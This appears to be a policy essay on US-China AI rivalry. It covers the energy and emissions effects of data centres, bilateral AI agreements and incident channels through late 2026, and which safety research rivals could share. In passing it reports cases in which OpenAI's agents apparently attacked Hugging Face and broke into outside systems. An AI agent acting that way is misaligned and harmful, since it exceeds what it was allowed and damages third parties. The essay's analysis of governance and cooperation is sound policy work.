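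The Energy Department has also stopped old plants from closing. In May 2025 it ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep running, eight days before its owner planned to shut it. By the end of the year it had issued similar orders for plants in Pennsylvania, Washington State, Indiana and Colorado. It cited the risk of power shortages, but in a July 2025 study it argued that retiring so many plants was inconsistent with winning the AI race.

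Keeping the Campbell coal plant open would add nearly 4 million tonnes of CO2 a year if it ran at half its capacity and gas plants would otherwise have supplied the electricity. Campbell can generate about 1.4 GW, so at half capacity it would produce about 6 TWh a year. Coal power releases roughly 1 kilogram of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, compared with roughly 0.4 kilograms for gas.

Not all of that can be attributed to China. Trump was promising to revive the coal industry in 2016, long before people in Washington were talking about an AI race. Fuel prices also affected coal use much more than the orders did. American coal consumption rose 10% in 2025 because gas had become more expensive, according to The Standard's *US leads global CO2 emissions increase in 2025 report finds*. The IEA estimates that switching from gas to coal added more than 75 million tonnes to American emissions that year.

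Developers are building gas plants beside their data centres because connecting to the grid takes too long. The IEA estimates that these plants could supply 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States. This is inefficient because, for a reliable supply, a site that generates its own power needs 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses. Easier permits may speed up these projects, but developers are probably rushing mostly because American companies are competing with one another.

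### Less efficient chips

The clearest link between the rivalry and electricity use is in China, where companies cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips. The IEA says that Chinese AI chips are significantly less energy-efficient than Nvidia's. In an April 2025 comparison by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system could do about 1.7 times as much computing as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 but drew about four times as much power, so it would need about 2.4 times as much electricity for the same calculation. The comparison uses rated performance, and actual efficiency also depends on memory and software. Both companies have since developed newer products.

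In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, after companies complained that those chips cost more to run. The local governments were in effect paying for extra electricity use so that China would depend less on foreign chips. This is some of the most direct evidence that the rivalry adds to energy demand.

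The extra electricity used by less efficient chips could be considerable. Suppose Chinese chips consume 70 TWh in 2030, about a quarter of the projected total for China's data centres. If the Chinese chips need 2.4 times as much electricity as the best foreign chips, the foreign chips could do the same work with 29 TWh, saving 41 TWh. If the Chinese chips need only 1.4 times as much, the saving falls to 20 TWh.

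However, this assumes that Chinese companies would do the same amount of work with better chips, and they would almost certainly do more. A company as short of chips as DeepSeek would use more efficient ones to train bigger models and serve more customers rather than to save electricity. American chip controls therefore make each Chinese calculation use more energy but may also reduce the number of calculations, so they could either raise or lower China's total electricity use.

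### Mines and refineries

Western governments are paying for mineral supplies outside China, partly because Beijing has shown it is willing to withhold its own. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years. In October the United States and Australia announced support for extracting gallium at an Alcoa refinery in Western Australia, a project that could provide up to a tenth of world supply.

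The environmental damage depends on the mineral. Gallium does little, although securing its supply is a serious problem. It is a by-product of turning bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium, so the Australian project should need little new mining. World output is also small, at under 1,000 tonnes a year.

Refining rare earths does more damage because it produces toxic and sometimes radioactive waste, and a guaranteed price encourages mining that might otherwise be unprofitable. But some of the new output will replace Chinese output, perhaps under stricter environmental rules. Most rare earth magnets go into products such as cars, wind turbines and industrial motors, so AI can explain only a small part of this mining.

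Trade barriers against clean equipment may matter more than new mines. China has about 99% of the world's capacity to make lithium iron phosphate batteries, the most common type for large-scale electricity storage. Data centres increasingly need batteries because the power draw of AI chips can swing by tens of megawatts in less than a second. If tariffs or export controls make batteries scarce or expensive, developers have another reason to rely on gas.

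### A bounding example

The following figures illustrate how large the effect might be. They are not an estimate, because nobody knows the true share.

If rivalry accounts for 10% of the 460 TWh growth in data centres' annual electricity use between 2025 and 2030, it adds 46 TWh a year by 2030. At 0.45 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, close to the recent data-centre average of 0.43 (180 million tonnes divided by 415 TWh), generating this electricity would emit about 21 million tonnes of CO2 a year. The table shows emissions in millions of tonnes a year for different values of rivalry's share and of CO2 per kilowatt-hour.

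| Share of growth due to rivalry | Extra electricity | Mostly clean grid (0.1 kg per kWh) | Average grid (0.45) | Coal (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 23 TWh | 2 | 10 | 23 |
| **10%** | 46 TWh | 5 | 21 | 46 |
| **30%** | 138 TWh | 14 | 62 | 138 |
| **100%** | 460 TWh | 46 | 207 | 460 |

21 million tonnes is about 0.05% of world energy emissions of 38.4 billion tonnes. Even if rivalry caused all of the growth and coal supplied all of the electricity, the share would be only 1.2%. Whatever the true share is, the rivalry between the United States and China was therefore not a major cause of climate change through data centres in this period.

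The effect looks larger compared with the yearly change in emissions, which rose by about 145 million tonnes in 2025. The central figure of 21 million tonnes is about a seventh of that, though it would build up over five years. The 46 TWh would also consume around 62 billion litres of water, at the recent average of about 1.35 litres per kilowatt-hour.

The strain could be severe in particular places. Producing 46 TWh in a year takes 5.3 GW of constant output, and the 21 largest AI sites under construction in the United States range from 0.6 to 5 GW each. A few such sites in one region could account for the whole amount. Data centres already use 20% to 30% of the electricity in some of the places where they cluster, compared with 1.5% worldwide. People in those places face the higher demand for power and water even if the world average is small.

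The table leaves out the effect of rivalry on electricity generated for users other than data centres. American power stations emit roughly 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. If policies justified by the AI race raised that by 1.5%, they would add another 21 million tonnes a year, even if no more data centres were built. Decisions about coal plants may therefore matter as much to emissions as the number of servers.

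### Reasons the effect might be smaller, or negative

Rivalry can also reduce electricity use. The IEA says trade restrictions could slow the growth of data centres, as could high interest rates, weak profits and local constraints. In its slow-growth scenario, data centres use 112 TWh less in 2030 than in the main projection. If restrictions arising from the rivalry caused about two-fifths of that shortfall, they would cancel out the 46 TWh in the example.

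Scarcity has also led Chinese developers to concentrate on techniques that reduce the computation needed to train and use AI. Because they usually publish their models, developers elsewhere can copy some of these techniques. Researchers cited by the IEA estimate that the computation needed for a given level of language model performance has halved roughly every eight months. But cheaper AI attracts more users and more demanding uses, and the agency expects total electricity consumption to keep rising despite the gains.

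China's electricity is getting cleaner as well. Its emissions fell by about 0.5% in 2025, and generation from coal fell by 1.4%, mainly because it added so much low-emissions power while demand grew more slowly. According to the IEA's figures, solar panels installed in China since 2019 avoided about 750 million tonnes of CO2 in 2025, about 35 times the central figure in the example. If competing in AI leads China to build more solar farms, the extra data centres will do less harm than the grid's average emissions would suggest. But China still burns a great deal of coal, and data centres may depend on it at night.

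Physical constraints limit how fast either country can build. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, and a president's eagerness to win the AI race does little to shorten that wait. Gas turbines take around five years, and in many places a grid connection takes five to ten. By January 2026, Texas had received requests to connect more than 230 GW of large users, mostly data centres, although the state's record demand is 85 GW. Developers will never build many of those projects. The Canadian province of Alberta received requests for 16 GW, more than its peak demand, and its grid operator imposed a temporary cap of 1.2 GW. In the second quarter of 2025, local opposition and other obstacles blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion.

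AI might also save energy elsewhere. The IEA estimates that wide use of existing AI applications could cut emissions in 2035 by about 5% of the energy-related total, far more than data centres emit. These applications include finding faults on power lines and tuning industrial equipment. But the savings depend on overcoming skills shortages, fragmented data and slow regulation. People may also use more energy services if they become cheaper.

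These savings do little to justify the race. Many of the tools that energy companies can buy today use older and simpler kinds of AI, and specialised scientific models are usually far smaller than frontier models. A country could have most of the benefits without racing to build superintelligence. If frontier AI greatly sped up economic growth, it could even increase energy demand. The IEA estimates that an AI-driven boost to the economy could raise world energy demand by 0.9% to 2.6% in 2035.

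### Hershock's case for coordination

Some critics object to the contest itself, regardless of how much electricity it uses. In *Beyond Digital Competition*, Hershock argues that the United States and China are treating AI as a game that one of them must win, and that either outcome would be bad.

Hershock calls the first ending "checkmate". One power sets the rules for data and AI everywhere, and the world loses the chance to learn from other approaches. The second is "stalemate", in which each bloc has its own rules and closes its data to the others. AI systems would learn only from data that reflect their own bloc's values, and the blocs would gradually lose the shared understanding they need to deal with problems such as climate change. They would also lose the benefits of pooled data. Hershock's example is health records, which could help AI track a new disease if countries shared them.

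He proposes "ecopolitics", in which countries remain different but arrange their differences to benefit one another. He compares this to an ecosystem, whose species depend on one another, unlike the many species in a zoo. He would begin with three rights for individuals: to keep the data they generate, to control what others use it for, and to deposit it wherever they like. Cooperatives would hold the data and decide which algorithms could be run on it.

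Hershock's ecopolitics uses ecology as a model for how states should relate to each other. He says it is consistent with conservation but is not a politics of conservation. His argument therefore gives no direct reason to think that energy or climate would be a good subject for the first agreement.

The weakest part of his proposal is that he does not explain why the Chinese state or American technology companies would agree to data rights that would take power from them. He concedes that the proposal may be naive. He also points out that people can use the same data repeatedly without exhausting it, unlike oil. But each use takes electricity, so analysing shared data much more intensively could put more strain on power and water.

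His point about closed data does apply to energy. Companies that want to use AI to run power grids need records of demand, faults and equipment, yet open data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, according to the IEA. China and the United States run two of the world's largest grids, and their engineers could learn from each other about tasks such as forecasting wind power even while their governments compete to lead in AI. Both countries would want to withhold details that could help an attacker cause a blackout.

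### Would energy reporting be an easier start than safety talks?

Both countries could take the more modest step of publishing comparable figures on what their data centres consume. Existing data are so poor that the IEA had to work out the electricity use of Amazon's data centres from figures on their water use. The IEA wants companies to disclose their energy use more systematically. The European Union already requires most data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report on energy and water.

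Washington and Beijing could each publish annual totals for the electricity and water that AI data centres use, and for the fuels that supply them. They could do this without agreeing on whether superintelligence is possible, admitting inspectors or giving up any capability. Both need such figures anyway, since a grid operator facing 230 GW of requests has to know how much of that demand is real. National totals would reveal little about any one project. Hourly readings from a single site would be much more sensitive, because they could show when a company was training a large model.

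Reporting is therefore technically easier than almost anything on the safety agenda, but it may not be easier politically. When China cancelled military talks with the United States in 2022, it also suspended climate talks. President Trump has since withdrawn the United States from the Paris climate agreement, and in 2025 his energy secretary threatened to leave the IEA unless it changed how it makes forecasts. The two governments have agreed to talk about AI, but climate has become one of the harder subjects to raise in Washington. A proposal about electricity prices and blackouts would probably be received better there than one about emissions.

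Reporting would also build less trust than its simplicity suggests. Each government could benefit from publishing the figures even if the other did not, so publishing them would be weak evidence that either would accept a limit that harmed its interests. Reporting could still be useful preparation, because officials would have to agree on what counts as an AI data centre, how to measure its power and what to do about military sites. Negotiators would face the same questions if they ever tried to limit large training runs. That is a good reason to start reporting alongside safety talks, without postponing the talks.

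## What the United States and China have agreed so far

By late November 2026, the United States and China had made three written commitments on AI. People would control any decision to use nuclear weapons, officials would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and the two governments would set up an incident channel to warn each other of a serious AI accident or attack. An American official had also described an agreement about other military operations, but neither government had published one.

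Much of the evidence comes from readouts, the summaries that each government writes after a meeting. The two sides almost certainly agreed on any point that appears in both readouts, but a point that appears in only one may be what that government hoped to get.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024. American officials said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, while Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round.

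The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation to the Geneva talks, and China sent its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The paper says the talks ended when the US presidency changed hands, mainly because the people in charge of them were generalists who had neither technical knowledge of advanced models nor authority over them. That may be part of the reason, but President Trump began a tariff war within months of taking office and might have dropped the talks whoever led them.

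In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their readouts, so there is little doubt about what they agreed. The commitment is narrower than the one the United States, Britain and France made in 2022, which also promised human control over actions critical to informing the decision. A leader could keep to the Lima statement and still rely on AI to detect an incoming attack or recommend a response.

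The statement also required little of either side. Neither was known to want a machine in charge of its nuclear weapons, and neither can check that the other is complying. Its main value is probably that China accepted the principle in talks with the United States. In mid-2026 Asia Society still considered the statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

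Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI, but only China announced it as a formal result of the summit. Asia Society noted weeks later that Washington had still not issued a matching statement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the summit as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry.

Both governments said they wanted a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu argues in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that the two summit readouts show the governments meant different things by this, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine. A dialogue on AI fits a doctrine of stability but is hard to present to voters as a deal, which may be why only Beijing announced it. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) was more hopeful and thought the summit had helped make talks on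 AI more pragmatic.

On 21 July, Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). OpenAI had worked out only the day before that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so the attack cannot be why the two governments decided to talk, although it may well have influenced what they talked about.

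Chinese state media and commentators offered a different explanation, according to Asia Times. They said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. But Trump and Xi had agreed on the dialogue two months before that conference.

### A proposal for alerts

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Bessent described this as a channel for communication, not anything like a treaty. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that controls on chips and chipmaking machines were not part of the talks.

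Chinese officials did not say whether they accepted the proposal. In their readout, which appears in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), they mentioned only candid and constructive exchanges. Four days later, the Commerce Ministry called the meeting the two countries' first AI dialogue under their system of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

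The trade talks gave both sides reasons unrelated to AI to get along. Their tariff truce and China's suspension of its rare earth controls were due to expire on 10 November, and the same round of talks covered extending the truce and making new tariff cuts. An agreement on AI alerts was an easy way to make the coming summit look successful. The agreement may still be sincere, but these other motives are a reason not to treat it as proof that either government had become much more worried about AI.

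Leaving chips out of the talks also made agreement easier. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation had used a meeting on AI risk to protest against American restrictions. In New York, the two sides could discuss accidents without first settling their largest dispute over AI, though it came up again in November.

### The Washington summit, September 2026

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). These were two of many items. The leaders also opposed tolls on international waterways and agreed that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to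 establish AI communication channel* (2026).

China's foreign ministry described the same two commitments but called the talks the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua, China's state news agency, nevertheless used "artificial intelligence" throughout its bulletin *Urgent* (2026).

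The difference in name is probably harmless, although an official who took "super intelligence" in the researchers' sense might think the channel did not cover an accident with an ordinary model.

A larger problem is that the two texts leave much open. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the governments had still not said who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As reported, neither text obliges a government to give a warning.

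The two leaders also spoke about AI differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's statement at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

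On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose, telling the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that it should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

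This went beyond anything the two governments had announced in September. China's public summary of that summit did not mention testing before release, according to EconoTimes. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. In iFeng's account, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), he called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture, and for careful management of differences, but did not take up Bessent's plans for testing. The plans are therefore best read as an American proposal.

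Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington restricted the renting of AI chips abroad. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. This account of the interview comes from a news aggregator, BigGo Finance, in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

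The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but he did not say what they would be or when negotiations would take place, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Two months earlier he had wanted to leave AI as it was, so this was at least a change of tone. But he also repeated his slogan about winning at the same press conference, with "SI" in place of "AI", as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports.

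The most specific claim about Shenzhen came from Bessent, in a CNBC interview on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in two very different ways. He first said humans should always be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover a drone that picks out its own target in the last seconds of flight. He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would not cover the drone and would require only what countries already appear to do.

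The agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. As Centrum.cz notes in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign ministry wrote in its readout that AI should stay under human control but did not mention limits on military systems. The Czech outlet also asks whether approving a whole operation would count as human involvement, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

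China's silence does not prove Bessent wrong. According to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the ministry also left out the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls, so its readout was selective. But the readout included a passage on human control of AI, which would have been the natural place to mention a military agreement. Perhaps the leaders agreed on a general principle in conversation and Bessent made it sound more definite than it was.

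A loose principle may do little to prevent the most likely accidents. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. A person would still be involved in each decision, but Liao fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on the AI's recommendations unless there are defined limits on which decisions humans must make.

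Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. The three leaders declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. Russia is not part of the dialogue on AI, which remains between the United States and China.

### Did the November exchange take place?

No published account confirms that the exchange due in November took place. The only specific date comes from the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, whose article *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and were preparing for it within their system of trade talks.

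The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen does not seem to have been the planned dialogue. On 24 November, five days after they met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. In the essay, Gilad Abiri, the critic of deregulation, suggests that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

Officials may have held the AI exchange without announcing it, but both governments would have had reason to publicise it if it had gone well. When American and Chinese officials discussed farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, the Commerce Ministry announced the talks the day after they ended, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

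### The wider forums

The United States and China have also taken part in larger meetings on AI but have seldom signed the same text. The table shows how each country responded to the main texts.

| Text or vote | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023** | Signed | Signed |
| **Seoul ministerial statement on AI safety, May 2024** | Signed | Attended but did not sign |
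| **Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, February 2025** | Refused | Signed |
| **New Delhi declaration on AI, February 2026** | Signed | Signed |
| **Hague call to action on military AI, February 2023** | Signed | Signed |
| **US-led declaration on military AI, 2023** | Wrote it | Did not sign |
| **Seoul blueprint on military AI, September 2024** | Signed | Did not sign |
| **A Coruña text on military AI, February 2026** | Did not sign | Did not sign |
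| **UN vote to appoint a scientific panel on AI, February 2026** | Against | For |

At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. This is still one of the clearest statements about extreme risk that the United States and China have both signed. Later summits gave less attention to safety. The New Delhi declaration had more than 80 signatories, partly because it contained no binding commitments.

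In Seoul, the Chinese company Zhipu went further than its government by joining 15 other developers in promising to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model whose severe risks they could not keep below agreed limits. These promises are voluntary, but they suggest that Chinese developers can accept the same safety language as American ones.

China signed the Hague text on military AI but not the American declaration or the Seoul blueprint, and by 2026 the United States had stopped signing such texts too. Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña, in Spain, accepted a text affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Nine months later, Bessent claimed there was a private understanding on much the same subject, which is striking because both governments had recently declined to support one in writing.

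The United Nations has become a more divisive forum for AI since 2024. That year the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping developing countries to use it, and each government supported the other's. In August 2025 the Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI and a yearly global dialogue for governments, whose first session is planned for Geneva in July 2026. Both cover only non-military uses of AI. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

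In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai, that would help countries share AI technology and coordinate their rules. The proposal came three days after the White House published its plan for winning the AI race. It appeals to countries that fear dependence on American companies, and it could give China more influence over international standards. Washington is unlikely to join a body it would see as a tool of Chinese influence.

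Both countries belong to Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC). Its chair, a Chinese diplomat, said on 17 November that members had reached an important consensus on AI, including its safe deployment, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. The chair gave few details.

### What each government wants from cooperation

The Trump administration wants to deal with China directly and on narrow subjects. It supports warnings about incidents and is interested in comparing testing methods. It opposes international regulation, and Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong rules to control or suppress AI. It also considers chip controls its own decision. Cui Fan, a Beijing trade scholar quoted in Global Times, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. Bessent made nearly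 the same point to CNBC, saying that the military understanding would not affect the competition.

China's government speaks more favorably of global governance. It supports a central role for the UN and says that AI must remain under human control, but it also wants access to technology and an end to the chip controls. Its general language on safety commits it to little, and it has said less in public than Bessent about what its officials would exchange. Some critics think China's aim is to prolong the talks. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, says the summits achieved Xi's goal "to keep dragging things out and keep talking".

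The American and Chinese positions overlap on accidents, misuse by third parties and loss of control, because neither government gains from these. The two governments disagree on who should have the best chips, and on whether rules should come from the UN or from direct deals between governments. Everything they have agreed so far falls within the overlap and requires neither to slow its AI development, which is probably not a coincidence.

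### How much further could they go?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that current relations allow. He argues, according to VOA, that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this kind of competition complicates any talks on cooperation. He still thinks dialogue could help the two governments understand the risks and build some confidence in each other.

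Kyle Chan sees an advantage in the same gap, telling AFP that Trump has more freedom to approve talks on AI because he is confident in America's lead. The two views are compatible, since the gap may make Washington more willing to talk without making Beijing more willing to accept limits. Chan also thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Asia Society puts more weight on an obstacle inside each government, which it calls the expertise-authority gap. CAISI, the American body with the most experience testing frontier models, has no authority over whether a company releases one. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing evaluations. An executive order that month set up classified testing of models' cyber capabilities, but companies take part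 voluntarily. In China, several ministries and the security services share responsibility, and none is clearly in charge of evaluating the most advanced models.

Bessent and He Lifeng, by contrast, have access to their presidents but few technical staff of their own for AI. Placing the dialogue under the trade talks gives it senior attention and regular meetings, but if the trade truce collapses, the dialogue could end too.

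If McGuire is right, better institutions would achieve little until relations improve. Asia Society's view implies that the two governments could go further once each has people who can evaluate models and speak on its behalf, which Asia Society expects to take at least one to two years. Events since September fit McGuire's view slightly better, because the leaders met again and added only spoken assurances. But two months is too short to judge, and Bessent's plan to compare testing methods would be a real step beyond September if Chinese officials took it up.

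None of these agreements has faced a serious test. Neither government is known to have used the incident channel, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is working yet. The two known cases in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems affected an American company and Australia's Medicare statistics service, so neither required Washington to explain itself to Beijing. The talks survived the chip rule of 16 November. Xi met Trump three days later and raised AI safety with him, but Xi was hosting a summit that week and had his own reasons to stay on good terms with Trump.

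## Which safety work rivals can share

Working together can be risky for the United States and China, even on dangers that both want to avoid. Research that makes AI safer may also make it more powerful, or reveal weaknesses in a country's computer systems. The level of risk depends on the kind of work.

### Four risks and four kinds of research

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four ways in which joint safety research could hurt a country that takes part:

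- It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it better behaved but also more capable.
- It could help the rival more than the country itself, which matters most to whoever is ahead.
- It could expose secrets. Researchers who want to estimate how badly an AI cyberattack would damage a power grid need to know how the grid works and where it is weak.
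- It could give the rival openings for harm, such as a chance to hide a backdoor in software that both countries use.

Bucknall and colleagues then judge these risks for four areas of research. Verification means checking what is claimed about an AI system, such as how much compute went into training it. Protocols are written procedures, including companies' safety frameworks and rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure is shared software and computers for safety research. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave.

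| | Advances dangerous capabilities | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

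Protocols get the lowest ratings because negotiators mostly write down what both sides already know, although governments sometimes use standard-setting to favour their own companies.

Verification research rarely makes AI more powerful, since it confirms a claim instead of discovering something new, but it carries practical risks. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also see how the owners protect it, and a country that helps design the verification equipment could include a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

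Sharing computers is riskier because researchers can use them for almost anything, though each country could also watch what the other did with them. Sharing evaluations is risky because testers look for ways to get the most out of a model, and a rival could use those methods to improve its own models. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" improved performance on many tasks, and developers have since built it into some of their models' standing instructions. Tests of whether a model can help with weapons also contain specialist knowledge that governments keep secret.

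These ratings are expert judgements. They are not based on a count of leaks from past projects, and the difference between "minimal" and "moderate" has no fixed size. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese affiliation, and the Chinese government might well worry more than they do about foreign inspectors in data centres. Two of them work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises talks between Western and Chinese scientists and so has a stake in cooperation.

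The paper does not compare the benefits of the four areas. Protocols may be the safest area partly because they contain little that is new. A single rating also hides large differences within an area, since a test for biased answers reveals almost nothing to a rival, while a test of hacking skill could reveal a great deal. The choice of topic within an area probably matters more than the choice of area.

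### Do safety talks give away know-how?

The usual American objection to safety talks is that China would learn too much from them. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes two ways this could happen. Developers could use a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks to train the model to give better help. Research into how models work internally, done largely to find out whether they are safe, has also inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. Those designs made AI easier to build for developers who are short of compute, as many in China are, without making it safer.

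Some leakage may be worth accepting. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) imagines a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, and argues that a country would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. Bucknall and colleagues recount a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared the basic design of permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These devices prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States gained from safer Soviet weapons, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about American ones.

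Real techniques will be harder to judge than Sheehan's example, because nobody can measure in advance how much safer or more capable a method will make a model. The objection about know-how is weak for published research, which Chinese developers can already read, but much stronger for unpublished tests and for the methods a lab uses on its own best model.

Experts disagree about whether chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are a good first subject. Asia Society thinks they may be the most tractable subject for an early technical exchange, since neither government wants third parties to have them. Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests in these fields contain some of the most sensitive knowledge. The two governments might avoid this problem by sharing safeguards but not the tests. Asia Society reports that since April 2024 American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models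 for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting and worked with the company on filters that detect dangerous requests. Other developers are now learning the method through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Chinese labs could perhaps learn it too without seeing the classified tests.

### What the proposals ask of each side

Recent proposals for cooperation differ mainly in how much each country would have to rely on the other. A country can make some preparations alone, without having to trust a rival. For instance, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), urges governments to protect model weights and algorithmic techniques and to encourage a strong safety culture among developers.

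Sheehan proposes what he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and the two would exchange lessons about new threats and how to test for them. The United States has done more of the technical research, while China has spent four years registering and testing models under detailed rules. Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from that system without copying its censorship.

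Sheehan does not expect either side to take the other's word. If Chinese officials claim to be testing for some danger, he thinks a long discussion will usually reveal whether they have thought seriously about it. This seems right, but a government's experts can understand a danger without the government holding back. Soviet biologists could have spoken expertly about the risks of anthrax while their government was making it. Sheehan accepts that the talks would not guarantee action, and would combine them with an analysis of the other side's interests.

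In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose regular meetings between technical experts from government agencies. The meetings would first cover cyberattacks, weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure, and would leave out chip controls, access to American models, and any pressure on China to give up open-weight models. Red lines might follow once the meetings had restored a minimum of trust.

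MacCarthy and Schonander therefore reject Chris McGuire's goal of agreements that would constrain AI development in both countries. In July they also thought Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, was hoping for too much in suggesting a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. Two months later the governments announced a crisis channel without red lines, which falls somewhere between Triolo's position and that of MacCarthy and Schonander.

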